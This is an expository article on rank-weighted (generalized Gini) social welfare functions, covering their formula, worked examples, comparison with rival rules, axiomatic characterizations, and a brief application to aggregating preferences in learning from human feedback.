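# Rank-weighted social welfare functions for combining the preferences of several parties

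## Combining several parties' interests in one number

A social welfare function is a rule that turns a list of utilities, one for each party with a stake in a decision, into a single number. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest number. Economists use these rules to compare income distributions, and engineers use them to share out telecommunications capacity and to time traffic signals. A rank-weighted social welfare function ranks the parties from worst off to best off, multiplies each party's utility by a weight that depends only on the party's rank, and adds the results. The best-known of these functions give the most weight to the worst-off party and some weight to everyone. They are named after Corrado Gini, the Italian statistician who published an index of dispersion in 1912 that economists later adopted as a measure of income inequality.

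A rule for combining preferences is needed when several parties score the same options differently and only one option can be chosen. A traffic-light controller runs one programme for the drivers on four roads, and a company may release one version of a chatbot to people who want different things from it. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers of automated systems generally just add up the users' utilities, and that the option with the highest total may sacrifice some users. Considering only the worst-off user can instead miss gains that other users could have had without making anyone worse off. Rank-weighted functions fall between these two approaches.

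Utility here means a number that measures how well an option serves one party, such as an income, a probability of receiving a transplant, or a score from a trained model. Unlike a ranked ballot, which records only the order of a voter's options, utilities also record how far apart the options are. Rank weights also require utilities to be comparable between parties, because the parties can be ordered from worst off to best off only if a 5 for one party means the same as a 5 for another. This is a strong requirement, and it causes much of the difficulty in applying these functions to human feedback.

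### The formula

Suppose there are $n$ parties, and write $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ for their utilities under some option, sorted from lowest to highest. The rank-weighted welfare of the option is

$$W(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n > 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k = 1.$$

The weight $w_1$ applies to the worst-off party, $w_2$ to the next worst off, and so on. Because the weights depend only on rank, $W$ stays the same if two parties swap utilities. Philosophers call this property anonymity. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explains that the pattern of well-being matters, regardless of who is at each level.

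If the weights never increase from the worst-off party to the best-off, $W$ is a generalized Gini welfare function, a family usually credited to Weymark's *Generalized gini inequality indices* (1981). Siddique and colleagues require the weights to fall strictly at every step, which excludes the plain average. Computer scientists call any rank-weighted sum an ordered weighted average (OWA), whatever its weights. Moral philosophers call the same idea rank-weighted utilitarianism, and its best-known defender is Lara Buchak.

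$W$ can also be written as the lowest weighted sum of utilities over all possible ways of assigning the $n$ weights to the parties. This works because the sum is lowest when the largest weight goes to the smallest utility, the second largest to the second smallest, and so on. Siddique and colleagues use this form to show that $W$ is concave and piecewise linear. Within any region where the order of the parties stays fixed, $W$ is an ordinary weighted sum, and it bends only where two parties change places.

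### The standard Gini weights

The formula does not specify how steeply the weights rise from the best-off party to the worst-off. The most common choice uses the odd numbers. The best-off party gets a weight of 1, the next gets 3, and so on up to $2n-1$ for the worst-off, with each weight divided by $n^2$, the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, uses these weights throughout. For two people, the weights are 3/4 for the worse-off and 1/4 for the better-off, so an even split of (2, 2) scores 2, while (4, 0), with the same total, scores 1.

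The odd numbers come from drawing a party at random, putting it back, drawing again, and recording the lower of the two utilities. With four parties there are sixteen equally likely draws. The recorded utility belongs to the worst-off party in seven of them, the next party in five, the next in three, and the best-off party in one, when it is drawn both times. The average recorded utility over the sixteen draws is exactly $W$ with the standard Gini weights. Creedy and Subramanian (2022), in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, trace this interpretation to the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1973 derived the Gini measure by giving each pair of people the welfare of its poorer member.

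The link with the Gini coefficient takes one more step. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. Averaged over all the draws, that gives the mean utility $\mu$ minus half the average gap. The Gini coefficient $G$ is by definition half the average gap divided by the mean, so half the average gap is $\mu G$, and

$$W(u) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(2n-2k+1)\,u_{(k)} = \mu\,(1-G).$$

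Gini welfare is the mean reduced in proportion to inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient. A coefficient of 0 (everyone equal) leaves the mean unchanged, and a coefficient near 1 (one party has nearly everything) removes almost all of it. The coefficient is meaningful only when the mean is positive, a restriction that doesn't apply to the weighted sum.

Because the weights add up to one, a distribution in which every party has the same utility $c$ has welfare $c$. The marked-down figure $W(u)$ is therefore the utility level that, if every party had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent. Creedy and Subramanian credit it to Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work, in which he measured inequality as the proportion by which the equivalent falls short of the mean. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* interprets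 both Atkinson's measures and the Gini coefficient as the share of the mean lost to inequality.

Two variations are common. Creedy and Subramanian weight by reverse rank, so four parties get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 (divided by 10) instead of 7, 5, 3 and 1 (divided by 16). The difference is negligible in a national income survey but noticeable with a handful of parties. The other variation keeps the random-draw interpretation but makes the weights steeper by drawing more than two parties and keeping the lowest utility each time. With four parties and three draws, the weights are 37, 19, 7 and 1 (divided by 64). A single draw gives the plain mean, and as the number of draws grows, the function approaches the utility of the worst-off party.

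### Four parties and three options

Suppose four parties face three options, and that the parties stand in the same order, from worst off to best off, under each of them (ties aside):

- P gives them 2, 6, 8 and 12.
- Q gives them 5, 5, 6 and 8.
- R gives them 5, 5, 5 and 5.

The totals for P, Q and R are 28, 24 and 20, so P ranks first by sum. Under the standard Gini weights, the welfare of P is $(7\cdot 2 + 5\cdot 6 + 3\cdot 8 + 1\cdot 12)/16 = 80/16 = 5$. The same calculation gives $86/16 = 5.375$ for Q and 5 for R, so Q ranks first. Moving from P to Q takes 1, 2 and 4 units from the upper three parties and gives the worst-off party only 3, but each of those 3 units has a weight of 7, so the weighted gain is 21 and the weighted loss is 15.

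The tie between P and R illustrates the equally distributed equivalent. P has a mean of 7 and a Gini coefficient of 2/7, and by this standard it is exactly as good as giving everyone 5. A decision-maker who accepts the standard weights would therefore give up to 8 of P's 28 units to eliminate its inequality. Anyone who thinks that is too much to give up has a reason to prefer flatter weights. With the reverse-rank weights of Creedy and Subramanian, P scores 5.4 and Q 5.5, so Q still ranks higher, but by a much smaller margin.

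Moving from Q to R leaves the two worst-off parties at 5 but lowers the third from 6 to 5 and the fourth from 8 to 5. Making better-off parties worse off without making anyone better off is called levelling down. Maximin, the rule that maximizes only the utility of the worst-off party, gives Q and R the same score of 5, so it gives no reason to choose Q over R. A rule that minimized the Gini coefficient would be worse, because it would rank R above Q. The coefficient is 0 for R and about 0.10 for Q.

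*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) compares several fairness objectives for programmes in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Each patient-donor pair's utility is its probability of finding a match. A plan that matches nobody gives every pair a probability of zero, so its Gini coefficient is 0, the best possible value. Gini welfare is the mean utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, so the same plan has a Gini welfare of 0, the worst possible value. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) classes the Gini coefficient as a pure fairness measure, one that takes no account of efficiency, and advises using such measures only when equity is the sole concern.

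Positive weights rule out levelling down altogether, and the argument is short. Lower one or more utilities, raise none, and sort the list again. Whatever reshuffling takes place, the lowest number in the new list is no higher than the lowest in the old one, the second lowest is no higher than the second lowest, and so on to the top. At least one of these numbers has fallen. If every place in the line carries a positive weight, the weighted sum must fall too. From Q to R it falls by $(3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3)/16 = 0.375$. Maximin escapes the argument because its weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a loss at a place with zero weight leaves no trace in the sum. (Philosophers disagree about whether levelling down is ever good in some respect, which is a separate question from whether a rule should recommend it.)

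Not everyone wants the best-off party's weight to be positive. Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, finds it worrisome that any rise in the top income raises Sen's function $\mu(1-G)$, even though it also widens the gap. For two people with incomes $y_1 < y_2$ he proposes instead

$$(1-s)(y_1+y_2) - s\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(y_2-y_1),$$

where the second term measures the stress that the poorer person feels at having less, and $s$ sets how much that stress counts. Collecting terms shows that this is itself a rank-weighted sum, with $1-\tfrac{1}{2}s$ on the lower income and $1-\tfrac{3}{2}s$ on the higher. At $s = 1/2$ it reproduces the standard Gini weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Above $s = 2/3$ the weight on the higher income turns negative, and destroying some of the richer person's money counts as progress.

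Much of this disagreement is about what the numbers represent. Stark's numbers are incomes, and on his account a gain at the top hurts poorer people who see it. If the utilities already include that hurt, taking money from the rich person raises the poor person's utility. It is then no longer levelling down, and a function with positive weights can count it as an improvement. The objection therefore has much less force against functions of utility than against functions of income.

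### The rival functions

The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of the parties' utilities, which gives every party's gain the same weight. It is the rank-weighted function with all weights equal. The mean ranks options the same way as the sum when the number of parties is fixed.

Maximin scores an option by its lowest utility, and its usual philosophical source is John Rawls's difference principle. Leximin also takes the other parties into account. It compares the worst-off parties first, then the next worst off if they tie, and so on until it finds a difference. This gives the worse off absolute priority, so no gain to a better-off party, however large, can make up for even the smallest loss to a worse-off one. Siddique and colleagues obtain leximin as a limit of the generalized Gini functions by letting each weight become infinitely larger than the next.

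The Nash product multiplies the parties' utilities instead of adding them, so a given percentage gain counts the same for every party. It is useful mainly when every utility is positive, because a single zero makes the product zero however well the other parties do.

The power-mean family, which economists associate with Atkinson, raises each utility to the power $1-\varepsilon$, averages the results, and then undoes the power. *Operational Research* (2023) describes the same range of rules under the name alpha fairness, where a parameter of 0 gives the sum, 1 the Nash product, and the limit at infinity maximin.

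The exponential family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, has the form $-\frac{1}{a}\ln\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-a u_i}\big)$. A larger $a$ gives more weight to the worse off. Unlike the power means, which respond to ratios between parties' utilities, this family responds to absolute gaps, so adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes its ranking of the options.

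The table gives the scores of the three options under each rule, with $\varepsilon = 2$ for the power mean and $a = 0.5$ for the exponential function.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 28 | 24 | 20 | P |
| Standard Gini | 5 | 5.375 | 5 | Q |
| Maximin | 2 | 5 | 5 | Q and R tie |
| Leximin | third | first | second | Q |
| Nash product | 1,152 | 1,200 | 625 | Q |
| Power mean | 4.57 | 5.78 | 5 | Q |
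| Exponential | 4.42 | 5.69 | 5 | Q |

Five of the seven rules agree on Q, so this example alone does little to distinguish rank weights from their closest competitors. They differ in their reason for giving a party priority. The power-mean and exponential functions are prioritarian, meaning that they apply the same concave function to each party's utility, and a party's priority depends on its own utility level. According to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, functions of this kind cover the whole range between the sum and leximin. Generalized Gini functions also range between the sum and leximin, but under them a party's priority depends on how many others are worse off.

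Standard Gini weights and the power mean differ in the rate at which they trade one party's gains against another's. In option P, a small gain for the party at 2 is worth seven times the same gain for the party at 12 under the Gini weights, and thirty-six times as much under the power mean with $\varepsilon = 2$. If the top party rises from 12 to 1,200, the Gini rate is still seven to one, but the power-mean rate rises to 360,000 to one. If the four parties are instead at 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03, the power-mean rate falls almost to one to one, while the Gini rate remains seven to one. Creedy and Subramanian make the same point with the leaky bucket, a thought experiment about how much of a transfer from rich to poor a judge would allow to be lost. Under Gini weights, the acceptable loss depends only on the ranks of the giver and receiver, not on their incomes.

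Whether weighting by rank is an advantage depends partly on how accurate the utilities are. Rank weights stay bounded when one party reports an enormous utility, but they can change sharply when measurement error puts two nearly equal parties in the wrong order.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for fitting a language model to what people want, and it needs a single number to maximize just as a public planner does. People look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. From many such comparisons the developers train a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$; in the usual set-up, the larger the difference between two scores, the more probable it is that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The developers then train the language model itself, called the policy because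 it assigns a probability to each possible response, so as to raise the average score. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which gives the objective

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from the other's. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared, and without it the policy tends to find strange responses that score well but help no one. If the comparisons come from many people, a single reward model blends their judgments, and a group that supplied few comparisons has little influence on the result. To train on a rank-weighted objective, a developer needs a separate reward estimate for each party, because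 the objective requires sorting the parties' utilities.

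## The axioms that lead to rank weights

Economists compare social welfare functions by the axioms they satisfy, which are general conditions on how a function may rank lists of utilities. A characterization theorem identifies exactly which functions satisfy a given set of axioms, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to choose among those functions.

These theorems grew out of attempts to avoid Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility result. Arrow considered rules that use only the order in which each party ranks the options, and proved that such a rule can satisfy a few mild conditions only if one party dictates every decision. In 1970 Amartya Sen let rules also use utilities, including comparisons of utility between parties, which made several rules possible. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys many of the results that followed.

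### Six axioms

Let $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ and $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$ be the lists of $n$ parties' utilities under two options. Write $u \succeq v$ if $u$ is at least as good as $v$, $u \succ v$ if it is better, and $u \sim v$ if the two are equally good. The rule must rank every pair of lists, and the ranking must be transitive.

- Anonymity: exchanging utilities between parties makes no difference, so $u \sim (u_{\pi(1)}, \dots, u_{\pi(n)})$ for every reordering $\pi$ of the parties.
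- Strong Pareto: an option is better if it is better for some party and worse for none. If $u_i \ge v_i$ for every $i$ and $u_j > v_j$ for at least one $j$, then $u \succ v$.
- Continuity: rankings do not jump. If a sequence of lists converges to $u$ and every list in it is at least as good as $v$, then $u \succeq v$, and the same holds with "at most as good".
- Pigou-Dalton: a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off party does no harm. If $v_i > v_j$ and $0 < \varepsilon \le v_i - v_j$, then taking $\varepsilon$ from party $i$ and giving it to party $j$ produces a list at least as good as $v$.
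- Separability: parties who are unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Let $u_M$ and $v_M$ be the utilities of the affected parties, and $c$ the utilities of everyone else, the same under both options. Then $(u_M, c) \succeq (v_M, c)$ exactly when $(u_M, c') \succeq (v_M, c')$, for any other $c'$.
- Invariance to a common change of zero and unit: $u \succeq v$ exactly when $(a + bu_1, \dots, a + bu_n) \succeq (a + bv_1, \dots, a + bv_n)$, for any number $a$ and any positive $b$.

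According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, continuity eases the worry that a slight measurement error could overturn a decision. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks the list $(1+\varepsilon,\, 2)$ above $(1, 3)$ for every positive $\varepsilon$ but below it when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

The last axiom, invariance, requires the ranking to stay the same when all parties' utilities are converted to a new scale in the same way, as temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Statements such as "A is worse off than B" and "A's gain is half of B's loss" remain true after the conversion. "A is twice as well off as B" may not, so a rule that meets the axiom cannot depend on statements of that kind.

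### What full separability leaves

Separability has a practical attraction. If it holds, as d’Aspremont and Gevers point out, a decision-maker need not settle exactly who belongs to the population, provided that everyone with an interest in the matter is included. But it combines with the other axioms to rule out nearly everything. In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers published a theorem for three or more parties. With strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and invariance to a common change of zero and unit, only three kinds of rule remain:

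- weak utilitarianism, under which a larger total always wins, though some further rule may break ties between equal totals;
- leximin;
- leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which gives absolute priority to the best-off party.

Pigou-Dalton rules out leximax, because under leximax a transfer away from the best-off party is a loss. Continuity rules out both leximin and leximax and leaves the plain sum, a result that Eric Maskin also reached in 1978. The original theorem is slightly more general, because Deschamps and Gevers assumed a condition weaker than anonymity. It also permits weighted sums in which each weight belongs to a particular party, whatever that party's rank. Adding anonymity makes those weights equal.

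So a decision-maker who accepts all these axioms must either ignore distribution entirely (except perhaps in ties) or give the worst off absolute priority. Every generalized Gini function lies between these extremes, and those with unequal weights violate separability if there are at least three parties.

### An unaffected party changes the verdict

In an example with three parties, A, B and C, the weights are 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. Option x gives A a utility of 4 and B a utility of 8. Option y gives A 5 and B 6. C has the same utility under both.

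If C has 0, C is the worst off under both options. Option x scores $5\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 8 = 20$ and y scores $5\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 5 + 1\cdot 6 = 21$, so y wins. If C has 10, C is the best off under both options. Now x scores $5\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 8 + 1\cdot 10 = 54$ and y scores $5\cdot 5 + 3\cdot 6 + 1\cdot 10 = 53$, so x wins.

A and B have the same utilities in both cases, and moving from x to y gives A one unit and takes two from B. With C at the bottom, A and B hold the second and third ranks, whose weights are 3 and 1. A's gain then counts for 3 and B's loss for 2, so the weighted sum ranks y above x. With C at the top, they hold the first and second ranks, whose weights are 5 and 3. A's gain then counts for 5 and B's loss for 6, so the ranking reverses. The unweighted sum ranks x higher in both cases and leximin ranks y higher in both, as separability requires.

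C's exact utility affects the margin only between 4 and 8. At 4 or below, y wins by one point, and at 8 or above, x wins by one point. Between these levels, C changes places with A or B under at least one of the options, and the verdict flips when C's utility passes 7.5. Rank-weighted functions still satisfy a weaker form of separability, restricted to equally ordered lists. If two sorted lists have the same utility at some rank, replacing that shared utility with another does not change the verdict, provided that both lists stay in order. Lowering C's utility from 0 to −5 meets this condition, but raising it from 0 to 10 does not, because C moves from the first rank to the third.

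Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether an unaffected party should ever matter. The weaker axiom also has critics as a technical condition. In *On weighted utilitarianism and an application*, Balasubramanian (2014) finds it bizarre and sees little moral sense in it apart from its connection with full separability. Its technical role becomes clear once anonymity is assumed, because any list can then be sorted before it is compared.

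### From the axioms to the weights

In 1988 Udo Ebert showed that a rule belongs to John Weymark's generalized Gini family exactly when it satisfies the six axioms above, with separability weakened to hold only among equally ordered lists.

Ebert's proof used functional analysis. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, found an elementary proof. It starts by finding the common level at which two neighbouring parties would be as well served as they are now. The argument takes four steps when continuity is one of the axioms.

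1. Take two parties at neighbouring ranks, with utilities $p < q$, and leave everyone else alone. Replace both utilities by a common level $m$. By strong Pareto, the result is better than the original if $m = q$ and worse if $m = p$. By continuity, some level in between makes it exactly as good, and strong Pareto allows only one such level. Write it as $m = (1-\alpha)p + \alpha q$. By Pigou-Dalton, splitting the total equally is at least as good as the original, so $\alpha$ is at most 1/2.

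2. The number $\alpha$ does not depend on $p$ and $q$. A common change of zero and unit can carry them to any other pair $p' < q'$, and the two lists remain equally good. The change moves the other parties too, but the weaker separability axiom lets them return to any levels that keep their ranks. Each pair of neighbouring ranks, $k$ and $k+1$, therefore has a single number $\alpha_k$. Choose weights so that $w_k : w_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_k) : \alpha_k$ and all of them add up to one. Since $\alpha_k$ is at most 1/2, the weights never increase.

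3. Evening out two neighbours in this way leaves the weighted sum unchanged, because $w_k p + w_{k+1} q = (w_k + w_{k+1})m$. Do it for each neighbouring pair in turn, again and again. Every new list is as good as the last, and the lists close in on one where every party has the same utility. That utility must be $W(u)$, the weighted sum of the original list. By continuity, the original list is as good as giving everyone $W(u)$.

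4. Strong Pareto ranks equal distributions by their common level. Hence $u \succeq v$ exactly when $W(u) \ge W(v)$.

With weights of 5, 3 and 1 (divided by 9), $\alpha$ is 3/8 for the lower pair of ranks and 1/4 for the upper pair. Option x with C at 0 is the list $(0, 4, 8)$. Evening out the lower pair gives $(1.5, 1.5, 8)$, evening out the upper pair then gives $(1.5, 3.125, 3.125)$, and evening out the lower pair again gives about $(2.11, 2.11, 3.13)$. Repeating these steps makes the lists converge to 20/9, or about 2.22, for everyone. This value is the equally distributed equivalent, so its existence follows from the axioms and needs no separate assumption.

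The same argument explains the result of Deschamps and Gevers. Under full separability, a third party can move from below the other two to above them, or between them, without affecting how one's gain trades off against the other's loss. The ratios of the first weight to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third must therefore all equal the same number $r$. The last ratio is the product of the other two, so $r = r^2$, and since $r$ is positive, $r = 1$. The weights are therefore equal, and the rule is the sum. The only alternative is to give up continuity and let $\alpha$ be 0 or 1, which makes one party's claims infinitely stronger than the other's and leads to leximin or leximax. Deschamps and Gevers's own proof takes about twenty pages by Balasubramanian's count, but it assumes less.

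Balasubramanian proves Ebert's theorem in a different way, which shows what each axiom contributes. On sorted lists, continuity, strong Pareto and the weaker separability imply, by a theorem of Gerard Debreu, that welfare can be written as a sum $g_1(u_{(1)}) + \dots + g_n(u_{(n)})$, with a separate increasing function for each rank. Invariance then forces each function's value at any point to equal the average of its values at two points equally far to either side, and these points can be as close as one likes. The graph of a continuous function with this property is a straight line, so each $g_k$ reduces to multiplication by a weight $w_k$. Only the final condition, that the weights never increase with rank, needs a transfer axiom. Moving $\varepsilon$ from a higher rank $j$ to a lower rank $k$, without changing the order, changes the weighted sum by $(w_k - w_j)\varepsilon$, which is never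 negative exactly when $w_k \ge w_j$.

Sakamoto shows that dropping continuity leads to a larger family of rules, which he calls the generalized leximin rule. It divides the ranks into consecutive blocks and compares the weighted sums of the lowest block first, moving to the next block only if there is a tie. The rule is a generalized Gini function (apart from how it breaks ties) if one block contains everyone, and leximin if each rank has its own block. A planner could, for instance, give the poorest tenth absolute priority over everyone else while allowing trade-offs within each group.

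The family becomes much larger without the weaker separability axiom. d'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, adapted to social choice by Ben-Porath and colleagues, that keeps continuity, Pareto and invariance but replaces separability with convexity. Convexity means that mixing the utilities of one option with those of a worse one never gives a result below the worse one. The rules that satisfy these axioms score a list by its lowest weighted average over some fixed set of weight lists. A generalized Gini function is the special case where the set contains one list of weights in every possible order. Another rule in the class takes the lower of two Gini scores calculated with different weights. Separability among equally ordered lists reduces the class to rules with a single list of weights, so doubts about that axiom count against the uniqueness of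 the Gini family more than against rank weighting itself.

### Which changes of scale leave verdicts intact

The power means and the exponential functions satisfy full separability, strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and Pigou-Dalton (the power means for positive utilities). Ebert's theorem excludes them only because of the invariance axiom. For example, two parties might have utilities $(1, 9)$ under the first option and $(2, 3)$ under the second. The power mean with $\varepsilon = 2$ favours the second option, but it favours the first if everyone's utility rises by 10. The exponential function with $a = 0.5$ also favours the second option, but it favours the first if all the utilities are divided by 10. Standard Gini weights favour the first option in all of these cases.

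The table shows which changes of scale can never reverse a function's ranking of two options. It applies when the Gini weights are unequal and the other functions' parameters are fixed, and it excludes the special cases where a power mean becomes the plain mean or the Nash product.

| Rule | Same amount added for everyone | Everyone multiplied by the same positive number | A different amount added for each party | Each party multiplied by its own positive number | Any increasing curve applied to everyone |
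|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | intact | intact | intact | can change | can change |
| Generalized Gini | intact | intact | can change | can change | can change |
| Leximin | intact | intact | can change | can change | intact |
| Power mean (positive utilities) | can change | intact | can change | can change | can change |
| Exponential | intact | can change | can change | can change | can change |
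| Nash product (positive utilities) | can change | intact | can change | intact | can change |

Each rule requires different information. The sum requires a common unit but no common zero, because adding 10 to one party's utility under every option adds 10 to every total. Generalized Gini functions require both a common unit and a common zero. Suppose A has 1 and B has 6 under one option, and A has 2 and B has 4 under the other. With weights of 3 for the worse-off party and 1 for the better-off party, the second option wins by 10 to 9. If we add 10 to A's utility under both options, the first wins by 29 to 24, since B is now the worse-off party. An arbitrary zero for each party can therefore decide who gets priority. This is a serious problem for reward models trained separately for each group. Leximin requires only comparisons of who is worse off than whom, not by how much.

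The Nash product needs no common unit across parties, but it needs a meaningful zero for each. John Nash, who introduced it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, measured each party's gain relative to the outcome if talks fail. In that form, the product also stays the same when a different amount is added to each party's utilities, because the utility of that party's fallback shifts by the same amount.

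Some of the rows have their own theorems. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity leave only the sum if adding a different amount to each party's utility must not change the verdict. With positive utilities, the same three axioms leave only the Nash product if multiplying each party's utility by a different factor must not change the verdict. They also report Ebert's results, which combine rank weights with curves. If verdicts only have to stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's utility, the weaker separability axiom and Pigou-Dalton allow rank-weighted versions of the exponential function as well as the generalized Gini functions. If verdicts only have to stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same factor, the two axioms allow rank-weighted versions of the power mean and the Nash product. Requiring both leaves only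 the generalized Gini functions.

Much therefore depends on whether the invariance axiom is reasonable. Balasubramanian doubts it for incomes because equality might matter more than average income once a society is rich, and a rule cannot reflect that if its rankings stay the same when every income is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same factor. The objection is weaker for utilities, because the curvature of a utility function can already reflect how much less money matters to a rich person.

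A more basic complaint is that the usual axiom does not distinguish a change in how well-being is measured from a real change in well-being. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, develops this point from work by Michael Morreau and Weymark. Suppose a planner applies a concave curve $g$ to incomes in dollars and weights the results by rank. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, a planner working in yen can apply $g$ to one hundredth of each income and reach the same verdicts. The choice of currency makes no difference, even though the rule is not linear. Sakamoto shows that once the axioms specify the unit and the zero in this way, they allow rules with both rank weights and curves. These rules respond to how badly off people are as well as to how many others are better off. A generalized Gini function does not respond to how badly off people are, because it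 ranks options the same way whether everyone is destitute or everyone has a thousand units more.

This reply works if the scale's zero and unit are meaningful, as they are for money or the probability of receiving a transplant. If they are only conventions, using a curved rule requires treating one convention as special, and the older theorem still applies.

### How steep the weights should be

The axioms require positive weights that never increase towards the best off, and nothing more. Flat weights pass, and so do weights that are almost those of maximin. The most widely used way of narrowing the choice is a family that David Donaldson and Weymark introduced in 1980, with a single parameter $\delta$:

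$$w_k = \frac{(n-k+1)^{\delta} - (n-k)^{\delta}}{n^{\delta}}, \qquad \delta \ge 1.$$

At $\delta = 1$ all the weights are equal, and at $\delta = 2$ they are the standard Gini weights. When $\delta$ is a whole number, it equals the number of parties in each random draw described earlier, but it can also take values in between. A larger $\delta$ makes the weights steeper.

The table gives the weights for four parties in rounded percentages. It also shows the best of the three options from the earlier example, which were P with (2, 6, 8, 12), Q with (5, 5, 6, 8) and R with (5, 5, 5, 5).

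| $\delta$ | Worst off | Second | Third | Best off | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | P |
| 1.5 | 35 | 30 | 23 | 12.5 | P |
| 2 | 44 | 31 | 19 | 6 | Q |
| 3 | 58 | 30 | 11 | 2 | Q |
| 5 | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0.1 | Q |

The switch from P to Q comes at a $\delta$ of about 1.66, and R never wins, however large $\delta$ becomes.

Sakamoto suspects that no axiom will settle how steep the weights should be, and that the answer may have to come from political compromise and from studying how people react to inequality. Bossert and Kamaga try to settle the form of the weights by characterizing a mixture of the lowest utility and the mean. Sakamoto is unpersuaded, objecting that their axiom sometimes requires widening a gap between well-off parties to narrow one between badly-off parties.

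### Populations of different sizes

The theorems so far hold the number of parties fixed, so they allow unrelated weights for four parties and for five. A natural way to link the weights is to require that duplicating every party, with the same utility under each option, does not change which of two options is better.

This restricts the weights. After doubling, the old worst-off party and its twin hold the first two ranks, so the weights of those ranks must add up to the old first weight. The next two must add up to the old second weight, and so on. More generally, the combined weight of the worst-off parties may depend only on the fraction of the population that they make up. Under the single-parameter family, the worst-off fraction $p$ receives a combined weight of

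$$1 - (1-p)^{\delta},$$

whenever $p$ corresponds to a whole number of parties. With $\delta = 2$, the worse-off half has 75 percent of the weight in a population of four or of four million.

The reverse-rank weights that Creedy and Subramanian use fail this test in small populations. With two parties, the weights are 2/3 for the worse-off party and 1/3 for the better-off one. An option with utilities of 0 and 60 then scores 20 and beats an option that gives both parties 19. If each party is duplicated, the weights become 4/10, 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10, so the two better-off parties share 3/10 of the weight instead of 1/3. The first option then scores 18 and loses to the second, which still scores 19. Under the standard Gini weights, the first option scores 15 both before and after the duplication.

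The formula with $\delta$ follows from one further condition, that adding a party who is worse off than everyone else does not change the relative weights of the others. The weights, before division by their total, must then come from one fixed sequence, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, counted from the best-off party downwards. Let the first term be 1, and let $A(k)$ be the sum of the first $k$ terms. If each of $n$ parties is replaced by $m$ copies, the copies of the best-off party must together keep that party's original share of the weight, so $A(m)/A(mn) = 1/A(n)$, or $A(mn) = A(m)A(n)$. The only increasing functions of whole numbers with this property are powers, so $A(k) = k^{\delta}$, and the $k$-th term is $k^{\delta} - (k-1)^{\delta}$. For $\delta = 2$ these terms are the odd numbers.

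Sakamoto warns against counting from the worst off when extending a fixed list of weights to every population size. The hundredth party would then have the same weight in a population of 100, where it is the best off, as in a population of 10,000, where it is among the worst-off one percent.

Consistency across sizes also affects how much a single party can count. Under the single-parameter family, the worst-off party's weight is at most $\delta$ times an equal share. With $\delta = 2$ and a million parties, its weight is about two millionths, so a small gain for it cannot outweigh a loss of the same size to each of three parties in the middle of the distribution. The mixture of the lowest utility and the mean is also unaffected by copying, but if the lowest utility makes up a tenth of the score, a party that is alone at the bottom keeps at least a tenth of the weight however large the population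 becomes.

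## Thought experiments for and against rank weights

A person can accept every step of the characterization theorems and still think that a function built on them ranks some options wrongly. Philosophers use imagined cases to look for such mistakes, and they have argued longest about levelling down.

### Levelling down

Derek Parfit posed a problem for the view that inequality is bad in itself in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*. Anyone who holds this view must think that something good happens whenever an inequality disappears, whatever the cause. If everyone who can see went blind, the inequality between blind and sighted people would disappear, so on this view the change would be better in one respect. Many people find this absurd, because the change helps nobody.

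Such a change never raises welfare under a Gini-type function with positive weights, but one can still ask whether the function treats it as better in one respect. Standard Gini welfare is the mean utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. Moving from Q (5, 5, 6, 8) to R (5, 5, 5, 5) in the earlier example lowers the mean from 6 to 5 and raises the second factor from about 0.90 to 1, which looks like a gain in equality outweighed by a loss of utility. But the same welfare figure is also a weighted sum of the four utilities, in which two terms fall and none rises. Since both formulas always give the same number, we can't use the function to determine which of them describes what matters.

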